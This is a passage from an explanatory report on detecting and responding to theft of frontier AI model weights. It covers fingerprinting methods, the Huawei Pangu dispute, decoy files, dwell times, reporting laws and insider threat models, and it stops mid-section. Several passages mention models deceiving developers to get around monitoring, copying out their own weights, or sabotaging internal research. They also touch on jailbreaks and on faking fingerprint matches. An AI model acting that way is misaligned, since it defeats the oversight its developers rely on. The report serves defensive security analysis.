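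Such tiny numbers depend on the assumption that unrelated models have randomly related channels. The benchmark results are easier to interpret. LeaFBench, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes it, contains 149 variants of models from seven open base models, made by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), merging, distillation and other common changes. Zhang and Goldstein compared five weight-based methods on it:

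| Method | Correct verdicts | Related models found when 1% of unrelated ones also match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 100% |

The best methods score close to the maximum on this benchmark, but its models are public and none was made to hide a theft. MDIR also worked in some harder cases. It linked a one-billion-parameter Llama model to the eight-billion-parameter model that Meta had cut down to make it. When the researchers added so much random noise to two models that they did little better than guessing on a standard exam, MDIR's score stayed above 99 percent of its maximum. The researchers concede that some deliberate disguises might still escape their current method.

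Other methods are less stable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two fingerprints based on the weights, PCS and ICS, became clearly weaker in some heavily fine-tuned models. The paper's method, TrFP, gave similarities close to 1 for all of these models. REEF, which did poorly on LeaFBench, kept fairly high similarities after quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision to save space.

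A weight fingerprint can also help to tell theft from distillation. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two random starts on two sets of text, and MDIR matched only the models that shared a random start. Training on the same text produced no match. A rival who starts from fresh random numbers and trains on another model's answers should therefore pass this test, as it should, because nobody has copied any weights. (LeaFBench includes distilled models, but the published scores cover all its variants together.)

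A match does not show who copied whom, or whether both models descend from a third. MDIR cannot yet reconstruct a family tree. A lab that wants to accuse someone also needs dated records showing that it had the model first.

### Recognising a model by its answers

An owner who finds a suspicious chatbot on the internet usually can't see its weights. If the owner has secret trigger phrases for its own model, it can try them on the chatbot and count how often it gets the expected replies. Whoever runs the chatbot can read what the owner types, so each phrase is safe only until its first use, and the owner would want a stock of them.

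The older trigger methods proved fragile in tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026). Researchers fine-tuned marked models on public datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, which completely erased Chain&Hash's triggers and made IF-SFT's unreliable. KinGuard's fingerprint survived better on every model. It also kept working nearly 100 percent of the time after merging, which combines the weights of two related models, while the two older methods quickly failed.

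Several other new methods report good survival after everyday changes:

- *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) replaces the fixed reply with a statistical pattern in the answers to a certain kind of prompt. The pattern remained detectable after all the fine-tuning the researchers tried, and after they removed 20 or 50 percent of the weights. Two older trigger methods failed the fine-tuning tests.
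- *FPEdit* (2025) found almost perfect survival under quantisation. Merging was harder, and the fingerprint appeared less often as the share of the unmarked model grew.
- In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), fingerprints still worked after quantisation, and most models kept theirs after fine-tuning on general and medical conversations.

These results are encouraging, but each paper tests its own method, mostly on small open models. Which method does best also depends on how the model is altered. In the tests in *EverTracer* (2025), an older method called HashChain held up fairly evenly under four kinds of pruning (cutting out parts of the network), while EverTracer held up better under merging. Two rounds of fine-tuning on a public dataset are also a modest test compared with what a state's engineers could do to a stolen model.

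These marks differ in how likely they are to survive distillation. A distiller sees only the answers to its own prompts and will probably never come across a secret phrase, so the model it trains should not respond to that phrase. A statistical pattern that appears in many ordinary answers could pass to a model trained on them, so finding one would be weaker evidence that someone had copied the weights.

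Owners can also test a suspected copy for knowledge that few other models have. Zhang and Goldstein cite a 2024 case in which people suspected that a model called Llama3-V was a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM. They gave it rare inscriptions from ancient Chinese oracle bones and checked whether it answered with the corresponding modern characters. The test provided evidence because an unrelated model would have had little chance to learn those answers. Similar answers to everyday questions are much weaker evidence, since Zhang and Goldstein point to research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

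### False matches, accidental and deliberate

The number of false matches grows with the number of models checked. If a method has a 1 percent rate of false matches and a lab uses it to check 1,000 models, one of which is a stolen copy, the lab should expect about ten false matches, plus the real one if the method finds it. Such a method can produce a list of suspects, but the lab needs a second, independent test before it accuses anyone.

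An accuser can also fake a match if the fingerprint depends partly on inputs the tester chooses. *SELF* (2025) shows that chosen inputs can make Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Meta's Llama2-7B under HuRef, although the two models are unrelated. HuRef had found 94.3 percent of related models on LeaFBench, so a good score on a benchmark with honest testers is weak evidence that a method would be reliable in a dispute between two companies. Both sides or a neutral examiner should set the method, inputs and threshold before a test is used to settle such a dispute.

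Neutral testing is a problem for a lab that keeps its weights secret, because the examiner has to see at least part of them. MDIR compares one pair of matrices at a time, so the lab could show the examiner only its vocabulary table.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei publicly released its model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen's weights were also public, so the accusation was of unacknowledged copying and false reporting rather than a break-in.

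The evidence was a weight fingerprint, listed as PDF in the LeaFBench results. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's four attention matrices, the parts that relate tokens to one another. This gives four curves that run from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves and calculated how closely two models' curves rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect correlation.

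For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Among the 12 models compared, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family between 0.4 and 0.9. Known descendants of other models also kept curves very similar to their parents'. The researchers concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had enlarged the existing model into a mixture-of-experts design and trained it further.

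Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Further evidence came from Huawei's published code, which contained a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team, as Zhang (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, but maintained that it had followed the licences and labelled the code properly.

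The notice fits Huawei's explanation at least as well as the accusation, since a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights. The fingerprint is stronger evidence, but at the time it rested on only 12 models, too few to establish how often unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.927. If neighbouring layers resemble each other, the curves also have fewer independent points than they seem to, which makes a high correlation by chance more likely. PDF later found 99.2 percent of related models on LeaFBench at a 1 percent rate of false matches, which makes the accusation more credible than it was in July 2025.

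The dispute remained unresolved. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy remains, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". Both sets of weights were public, so anyone with a suitable computer could repeat the comparison. A lab would have much less evidence to support its accusation if the thief had hidden the stolen weights.

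### Files that raise the alarm

All these methods require the owner to find a suspect first. Owners can instead set up a model file to alert them when a thief loads it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* explains how to do this with Pickle, a common Python format for saving models. A Pickle file can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. This is normally a security weakness because attackers can hide malware there, but NVIDIA's security researchers used it to insert a harmless instruction that looks up a unique internet address. The lookup alerts the owner, and the model still works as usual.

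A lab can use such a file as a decoy by giving it a tempting name and storing it where no employee has a reason to go. NVIDIA expects decoys to need almost no maintenance and, if placed well, to cause few false alarms. In its example, somebody takes the file and loads it months later, and the security team uses the resulting alert to find the mistake in the access settings that let the intruder in. The real weights may still be safe by then, or the thief may have taken them along with the decoy.

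The technique suits decoys better than the real weights. Security teams prefer a format called safetensors, which avoids the risk from embedded code, and it is questionable whether an alarm justifies putting frontier weights in a riskier format. The lab can use Pickle only for the decoys, though an intruder who knows that the lab uses safetensors might find a Pickle file suspicious. The alarm also has to reach the internet, so the lab receives no signal if a spy agency opens the stolen files on an isolated machine.

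Decoys may become more useful as AI agents carry out more intrusions. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect such agents to vary their behaviour, blend in with legitimate software and stay below the thresholds of tools that detect unusual activity. They recommend decoy systems designed to attract these agents. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so it does not have to distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour. The report covers decoy systems in general, though, and how often a decoy would catch somebody looking for model weights is unknown.

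### A thief who keeps the model private

If an intelligence service keeps a stolen model to its own machines and staff, the owner cannot compare the model's weights or question it. Testing every public model and finding no match would show only that nobody is openly offering a recognisable copy.

Distillers are easier to notice than a thief with the weights, who sends the owner no requests. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic identified the campaigns from connected IP addresses, details of the requests and other technical traces that differed from normal customer traffic.

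Governments may be able to detect more than labs can. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six firms in China of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies are evidently willing to go public about copying, but it is unclear whether they could spot a stolen model inside a foreign ministry. An intercepted message or a source inside the foreign programme could reveal the theft, though an agency might hesitate to tell the lab if that would expose how it knew.

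A defector's help would depend on what they brought. Testimony alone gives the lab nothing to test, although it could help the security team choose which months of old logs to search. A few saved answers might support a behavioural comparison. A defector who still had access could type in a trigger phrase and report the reply. Even a small piece of the weights would be far better evidence. Brown and colleagues' mark fits in one layer, and MDIR can work from the vocabulary table alone. Qwen2.5-0.5B's table has about 136 million numbers and takes up roughly 270 megabytes. A frontier model's table would be larger, but still a small part of a file that runs to terabytes.

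The thief could also expose the model by accident, for instance by leaving a server open to the internet or by letting a contractor build a public product on it. If someone noticed the resemblance and told the owner, the owner could run the same tests as on any other suspect model. The owner would be in a much better position if it had marked the weights before the theft, because it cannot add a watermark or a trigger phrase to the stolen copy.

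## What can still be saved after a theft, and how does delay change it?

An owner who discovers a theft can try to get the stolen copy back, but this rarely works because a thief can duplicate the files soon after receiving them. The owner can also try to limit the harm, for example by interrupting an unfinished copy or keeping the same thief away from the next model. A long detection delay rules out some of these steps, but others are still worthwhile after a year.

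### Getting the copy back

A company cannot disable stolen weights the way it can disable leaked passwords by changing them, so undoing the theft means finding and destroying every copy.

Recovering every copy of the stolen weights is feasible if one person has the files on one device, has not passed them on and lives where a court will act. The odds fall quickly as the number of copies grows. If investigators had a 90 percent chance of finding any one copy, independently of the others, they would have a 59 percent chance of finding all of five copies and a 35 percent chance of finding all of ten. Finding nine out of ten achieves little, because the thief can make more copies from the one that is left.

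If a thief takes an encrypted backup of the weights but not the key, the owner can still make the stolen file unreadable without recovering it. If the owner discovers the theft before the thief gets the key, it can encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old one. Nobody can then read the stolen file unless the encryption itself later fails. A lab therefore has good reason to treat the theft of an encrypted file as urgent, even though it looks much less serious than the theft of a readable one.

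### What each delay leaves open

| Detection delay | Likely state of the theft | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | The copy may be incomplete | Cut the connection, cancel the thief's access, save the logs |
| Days | The copy may be complete but still in few hands | Seize devices, freeze accounts, seek court orders |
| Weeks | The thief may be running the model or passing it on | Warn governments and likely victims |
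| Months or longer | The thief has used the model for some time | Close the route, protect the next model, correct estimates of what rivals can do |

An owner who learns of the theft early can also take all the steps listed for later detection. The times are rough estimates because they depend on how fast data can leave the lab's servers, and nobody has measured them in real thefts of frontier models.

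In the first hours after a theft begins, the main decision is whether to cut the connection. Someone on duty needs the authority to interrupt a service that millions of people use, on an alert that may be false. Ordinary cybercrime shows how little time there can be. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly report from Google's breach investigators, one group often breaks into a company and hands its access to a second group that does the serious damage. The median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so Mandiant advises companies to treat even minor alerts as urgent. Many of these groups want a ransom rather than a file, but the first sign of a weight theft could look just as minor.

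Cutting the connection doesn't necessarily remove the intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that attackers install on network equipment, where it routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up. An intruder with this kind of access could start copying again, so the owner has to keep searching for the intruder after the traffic stops.

Within days of the theft, the owner may be able to get a court to order the surrender of devices, or get a cloud company to lock the account that holds the files. These steps require a known person or company within the court's reach, as in thefts that end in a criminal case against an employee. They are nearly useless against a foreign intelligence service that keeps the files on its own machines.

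Within weeks of the theft, warnings become more useful than seizures. The owner still has an identical model, so it can judge the danger unusually well. It can remove the safeguards from its own copy in a secure setting and measure how much the model could help the thief with hacking or weapons. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the owner can run it on widely used programs and tell their maintainers what to fix. A government that learns of the theft can prepare its own networks. It may also consider retaliating, though it would need good evidence of who stole the model.

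An owner that discovers a theft months later can still close the route the thieves used, which protects every model it trains from then on. The discovery can also correct mistaken estimates of rivals. A government that sees a foreign lab with an unexpectedly strong model might conclude that the lab's researchers have caught up. If the model is stolen, the lab may be unable to build the next one by itself, which calls for a different policy. A government unaware of a theft can also rely on a lead that the theft has already eliminated.

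### Two models that leaked in public

In 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA, which it planned to release slowly to researchers and partners. The model leaked on the internet forum 4chan a week later, according to a proposal by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish for tighter security around AI research. The proposal's other example is a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Press reports suggested that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it.

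Both leaks were easy to detect because the models appeared on public websites. If the person who leaked LLaMA received it after the announcement, Meta's detection delay was at most about a week. Seizures and court orders help only while few people have the copy, so publication had made it too late for them, even though the table suggests that a week's delay should leave enough time. In cases like these, such steps can help only if the owner detects the theft before the model is published.

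Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, should credit the company. That modest request makes sense if removal would achieve little. Deleting the page would leave every downloaded copy in place, and anyone with a copy could post it again under another name. The same was true of LLaMA. Volkov and colleagues credit that leak with setting off a wave of work on open models, so many people had a reason to keep their copies. Demand for the leaked version faded because Meta later published the weights of newer and better Llama models.

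Nobody had to break into a data centre in either case. Meta and Mistral had sent the weights out themselves, so an egress limit would not have helped. A forensic watermark could have, if each recipient's copy had carried a different one, though only to show whose copy had leaked. Volkov and colleagues would rather have outsiders work in a guarded room without phones or storage devices, or on locked-down laptops that show the model's output but cannot save it. They accept that such measures may not prevent a leak forever and argue that it is still worth delaying one as long as possible. (They also mention speculation that the LLaMA leak was intentional, but offer no evidence for it.)

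The two cases are a poor guide to theft by a state. A leaker who wants the world to have the model makes the theft trivial to detect but leaves no realistic chance of containing it. A spy agency keeps the model secret, which makes the theft very hard to detect, but it also has its own reasons to stop the copy from spreading. If the owner does find out, there may be only one holder to worry about, which makes warnings about what that holder might do with the model more useful.

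### How long intruders go unnoticed

No public figures exist for detection delay in thefts of frontier weights, so the nearest substitute is dwell time, the security industry's measure of how long an intruder is inside a system before anyone notices. Mandiant's latest figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025:

| Kind of intrusion | Time before discovery |
|---|---|
| All investigations in 2024 | 11 days (median) |
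| All investigations in 2025 | 14 days (median) |
| Espionage in 2025 | 122 days (median) |
| North Korean IT workers in 2025 | 122 days (median) |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) |

The North Korean workers get remote jobs under false identities, so they resemble insiders more than hackers. Mandiant says that they and long-term espionage account for most of the rise from 11 to 14 days.

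Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of the cases in 2025, up from 43 percent a year earlier. Outside parties told them in 34 percent of cases, and the attackers told them in 14 percent. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, 44 percent of victims first heard from the attacker. Attackers mostly get in touch because they want money, so someone stealing weights for a government has no reason to contact the victim. Excluding cases where the attacker made contact, about 60 percent of victims found the intrusion themselves and 40 percent heard of it from outsiders.

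Victims also tend to learn of an intrusion later when outsiders have to tell them. According to a longform.social summary of Mandiant's findings, the median time to detection was 25 days for intrusions that outsiders reported and nine days for those that victims found themselves. Outsiders would probably be worse at detecting stolen weights, which a government can keep on its own computers, than customer records that turn up for sale.

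The overall median of 14 days is a poor guide for a lab facing a state, because quick and noisy crimes pull it down. The espionage median of 122 days is a better starting point. Dwell time starts with the break-in, and an intruder may spend weeks finding the weights before copying them, so the delay between theft and detection may be shorter. A lab that limits and monitors its outgoing data may also detect a theft sooner than the average victim. But Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the typical delay across all espionage is probably longer than 122 days. RAND's remark that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years is closer to the BRICKSTORM cases than to the espionage median.

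If a lab has no egress limit, a thief who goes undetected for 122 days would almost certainly copy the whole model. Under the limit of 10 gigabytes a day discussed earlier, a thief who began copying on the first day would have 1.2 terabytes by then, about a third of a 3.6-terabyte model, and all of it after 393 days. A limit that seems strict enough when detection takes 14 days may therefore be far too loose against a spy who goes undetected for months.

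Long delays also destroy evidence. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so if an intruder has been inside for 393 days, the company has lost the records of how they got in and most of the records of what they took. Sophisticated attackers also erase logs as they go. Mandiant warns that a company without proof of what left may have to assume and disclose the worst case. A lab in that position would have to treat every model the intruder could have reached as stolen, including some that may be safe. Mandiant recommends sending logs straight to a central store and keeping them much longer, which is a small expense for a company that already stores terabytes of weights. Even after a late discovery, investigators could then use the logs from sensitive equipment to determine whether the weights left at all, which is the most important question.

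### How stolen weights lose value

A frontier model loses its lead over time. Its developer releases a better one, competitors catch up, and eventually somebody publishes an equally good model that anyone can download for free. After that, the stolen weights give a thief little advantage over other people.

A simple calculation shows what this means for detection. Suppose the stolen model is L months ahead of the best free model when the theft begins, that this lead shrinks steadily to nothing, and that the thief's benefit in any month is proportional to the lead that remains. Plotted over time, the benefit forms a triangle. If the owner discovers the theft after D months, the share of the benefit still to come is a smaller triangle of the same shape:

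share remaining = (1 − D/L)²

This is the most that any response could take away from the thief. The table applies the formula to Mandiant's three dwell times.

| Lead over free models | Discovery after 14 days | After 122 days | After 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 85% | 11% | 0% |
| 12 months | 92% | 44% | 0% |
| 24 months | 96% | 69% | 21% |

Early delay does the most damage, because the thief's advantage is largest then. With a 12-month lead, the first month of delay eliminates 16 percent of the total benefit, and the last month less than 1 percent. Cutting the delay from four months to two weeks would save far more than cutting it from 12 months to eight. The size of the lead matters just as much. If free models are only six months behind, an owner who takes as long to notice the theft as the typical espionage victim can save about a ninth of what was at stake.

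A stolen model loses value more slowly for a thief who would otherwise have to train an equivalent one from scratch. If the computing power needed for that training keeps halving about every eight months, as it did until 2023, training a replacement would take 71 percent of the original amount after 122 days and 33 percent after 393 days. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* relies on this decline when it discounts very slow thefts. The decline is argued rather than measured, and the argument holds better for some uses of a model than for others. A thief selling access to the model loses customers once a free one is as good. A thief who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that is good enough and has no safeguards. That theft matters until equally unrestricted help is available elsewhere, and by then the danger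 is widespread.

A lagging country could also use a stolen model for research in the first few months, or train its own models on the stolen model's answers, and it would keep those gains even if it later lost the copy. This strengthens the case for detecting the theft early.

The formula also leaves out later models. If the route stays open, the thief can take each new model as it appears and will never be more than one release behind the owner. Closing the route after 393 days saves none of the original model's value in two of the three rows above, but it protects the full value of every later model. For an owner who learns of the theft very late, protecting later models is probably the largest remaining benefit of detection.

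### When the law requires a report

Discovering a theft can also create a legal duty to report it to the authorities. Three American states and the European Union have adopted rules that mention model weights. The rules differ on whether a developer must report a theft that has not yet injured anyone.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) to report every "critical safety incident". One kind is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". A theft that is not known to have killed or injured anyone does not meet this definition.

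The condition about injury appears to be deliberate. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The law's stricter 24-hour deadline, for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, applies only to critical safety incidents, so a theft that endangers people but hasn't hurt anyone seems to fall outside it as well.

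Three other kinds of incident might cover a theft indirectly. The first is harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from certain dangerous acts by a model. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if no one is injured. Oddly, a developer might have to report at once that a model tricked it and copied out its own weights, but could stay silent if a foreign intelligence service took the same file.

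New York first chose a broader rule in the original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, that version covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the compromise or release of model weights. A summary on Mondaq also lists unauthorized access to the weights. A theft could have qualified under this wording before anyone was hurt. Lawmakers then repealed the text and replaced it with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which uses California's definition, with the same condition about death or bodily injury. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

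The Illinois General Assembly also copied the definition, including the same condition, in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's rule is much wider. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, requires a report on any "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", even if nobody is hurt. Its glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor". Read literally, this even covers an intruder who opened the files but did not copy them. The duty applies where "the involvement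 of their model" led to the breach, which fits a model that escapes better than one that hackers steal, but the words "unauthorised actor" make it fairly clear that the rule is meant to cover both.

The code is voluntary, but companies have a good reason to sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that companies following the code comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way.

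| Rule | Must a developer report a theft that has injured nobody? | Deadline | The clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | 72 hours | has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
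| EU code of practice | Yes | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |

The answers in the second column apply to theft of the weights alone. A developer might have duties under other laws, for instance if the thief also took customers' personal data.

The EU code also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. "Resolved" means that the developer has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to deal with the remaining risks. A developer can therefore close the case without getting the stolen copy back, which would be impossible after most thefts.

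When the law doesn't require a company to disclose a breach, the company may keep it from the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a government. The public learned of the breach only through press reports in 2024. The hacker apparently didn't take any weights, but the case shows that disclosure can depend on the company's own opinion of who the intruder was.

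A report to the authorities would not make the theft public either, because all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. Officials may share them with other parts of government, which could lead to the warnings that help most in the first few weeks. But the reporting rules do not require the developer to warn likely victims itself.

### Deadlines that depend on knowing

Each of these deadlines starts when the developer learns something, so a theft that nobody notices creates no duty to report. If a thief starts copying on 1 March and the developer notices 122 days later, on 1 July, the EU code requires the first report by 6 July, 127 days after the theft began. The legal deadline accounts for five of those days, so detecting the theft sooner would speed up the report to the authorities much more than shortening the deadline would.

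The rules differ in how certain a lab must be before it has to report. In New York and Illinois, facts that support a reasonable belief are enough, and the EU code also covers a breach that the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood". A lab under those rules can't wait for an investigation to remove every doubt. California's law refers only to discovering an incident, which arguably gives a lab more time to investigate before the 15 days begin.

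Because of the injury condition in the state laws, a developer must know even more before it has to report a theft. It must know that someone took the weights, that someone has died or been hurt, and that the theft caused the harm. The harm may happen years later in another country, through a copy that the developer cannot observe. In many such cases, the developer would never learn enough for the reporting deadline to begin running.

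Rules of this kind also give developers a slight reason to monitor less closely, since a lab with poor monitoring will have less to report. The EU code partly corrects this. It requires signatories to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for outsiders to report problems to them. It also calls for them to keep records before anything has gone wrong, because the evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

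California and New York rely more on what developers promise. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for the first failure to follow its framework and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer whose framework promised to report every theft of weights, even if no one was injured, would presumably have to keep that promise, but neither state's law requires developers to make it.

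## How do labs' security plans model the insider?

A lab that promises to protect its weights has to decide which attackers to protect them from. Its own staff are difficult to plan for because they already have badges and logins. Treating all of them as likely thieves would make research very slow, so labs choose which insiders to plan for and accept some risk from the others.

### What a plan has to settle

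American government definitions of an insider cover contractors as well as employees, and access to buildings and equipment as well as to computers. Some also include inside knowledge of how an organisation works, so an engineer who can't open the weights but knows which server nobody monitors would qualify.

According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models on platforms where the filters against biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026. The vendors vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. But chatting with a model requires far less access than copying its weights, so a security plan that put these contractors in the same class as the engineers who run the servers would be of little use.

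A plan therefore has to distinguish between levels of access. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that around 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with model weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. Dean thought this was probably enough to keep both companies at SL2, and that Google might have reached SL3. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show how much a company's security level depends on the number of people with access.

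Insiders also have different motives, which affect what might give them away. Someone who sells weights for money has to find a buyer and receive the payment. A grievance may be obvious to colleagues long before the theft. Someone coerced, for instance by threats to relatives abroad, may want a way out and might confess to an employer who offered one. Someone recruited by a state is probably the hardest to spot, because professionals can tell them what to avoid. Other insiders act mainly out of political belief, as Klaus Fuchs did when he passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

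A plan also has to assume either that the insider acts alone or that they have help. A rule that two people must approve each request for the weights stops a lone thief but may not stop two who work together. An insider can also help hackers abroad by switching off an alert while they copy the weights.

### Anthropic's classes of insider

In its May 2025 report on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorted insiders like this:

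| Class | Who belongs to it | Covered by the ASL-3 security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An insider without access to systems that process weights, either standing or temporary | Yes |
| Sophisticated | An insider who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access | No |
| State-compromised | An insider working for a state, willingly or under pressure | No |

The company defined only the first two classes, so the description of the third relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. The label "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to an insider's access rather than their skill. It covers a junior engineer who can request access for an afternoon but not an expert hacker in the finance department, who counts as a basic insider.

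The classes also use two different criteria, since the first two depend on what a person can access and the third on whom the person works for. A receptionist who secretly works for a foreign government has basic access but falls outside the standard because of that employer. A lab can check who has access to a server but usually can't tell who is a spy, so in practice it has to apply the same controls to the receptionist either way. Excluding state-compromised insiders therefore mainly limits what the company claims for its controls.

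### The change of May 2025 and the dispute over it

Until 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy then excluded everybody in the lower two rows of the table. Anthropic (2026) describes this change on its policy page as a minor revision to a footnote. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, but the footnote excludes those whose work brings them near the weights.

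Anthropic explained the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company was concerned about two dangers from models at this level. One was that large numbers of people with basic scientific training would get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get this help through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through a stolen model. The relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore added little to the total risk. The other danger was that AI systems would sabotage research inside the company, which generally doesn't require theft.

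The argument about weapons holds for a thief who keeps the model or sells it to one buyer, but it is much weaker for a leaker. A public leak like that of Mistral's model would give many people a copy without safeguards, which is what Anthropic was trying to prevent. Anthropic planned to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak, but it cannot fix a copy on someone else's computer.

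It is also unclear how many employees "relatively few" means. If Dean's figure of 1,000 is roughly right, the standard leaves out a large part of the research staff. Anthropic's argument is considerably stronger if only a few dozen people can request access.

The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it released its first model under it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's critique of a later Anthropic report, argues that labs should face a much higher bar for relaxing a rule, especially when an event is about to test it. Labs make commitments in advance because people under pressure to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule shouldn't apply. However, Anthropic published the change with its reasons, and it had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection.

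The company's reasoning may well have been sincere, but the change also relaxed a standard that it would probably have failed to meet. More than a year later, in its August 2026 risk report, the company still described its security as insufficient against sophisticated insiders.

### Approval by a second person

Leaving sophisticated insiders out of the standard did not mean doing nothing about them. In the system that Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs the weights must:

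1. log in with a physical security key;
2. give a reason for the request;
3. get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request;
4. finish before the permission expires, which happens automatically.

This control matters most for the people the standard excludes, because they can make such a request. It is mainly meant to prevent theft, but it also helps detect it. When nobody has standing access, the security team has fewer accounts to watch, and any access without a matching request is suspicious. Each request also leaves a record of who asked, who agreed and why, which could help an investigator a year later.

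Requiring a second person's approval is less effective against a thief whose job gives them good reasons to request access. The second person may see a routine request from a trusted colleague and approve it within seconds. Approval works better if it covers only the task described, so that a researcher who needs to test a model can run it without being able to copy its weights.

Anthropic had outlined this direction in its non-binding plans for ASL-3 in October 2024. The plans included several clearance levels for staff, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, and code review to remove standing privileges. They also included measures to catch an insider in the act, such as decoy weights and exercises in which testers act as malicious employees. Decoys are less likely to fool an insider than an outsider, because an insider may know where the real files are.

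### How likely is a spy among 200 people?

Dean's forecast starts with 0.5 percent of privileged staff at the leading American company being compromised, and this share rises to 1 percent in 2026. "Compromised" here means actively leaking sensitive information to the other side, as a spy or under coercion. If each of n people has the same chance r of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

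1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For 200 people, this comes to 63 percent at the lower rate and 87 percent at the higher one. The table also shows the chance of at least two compromised people, the minimum needed to defeat two-person approval by collusion.

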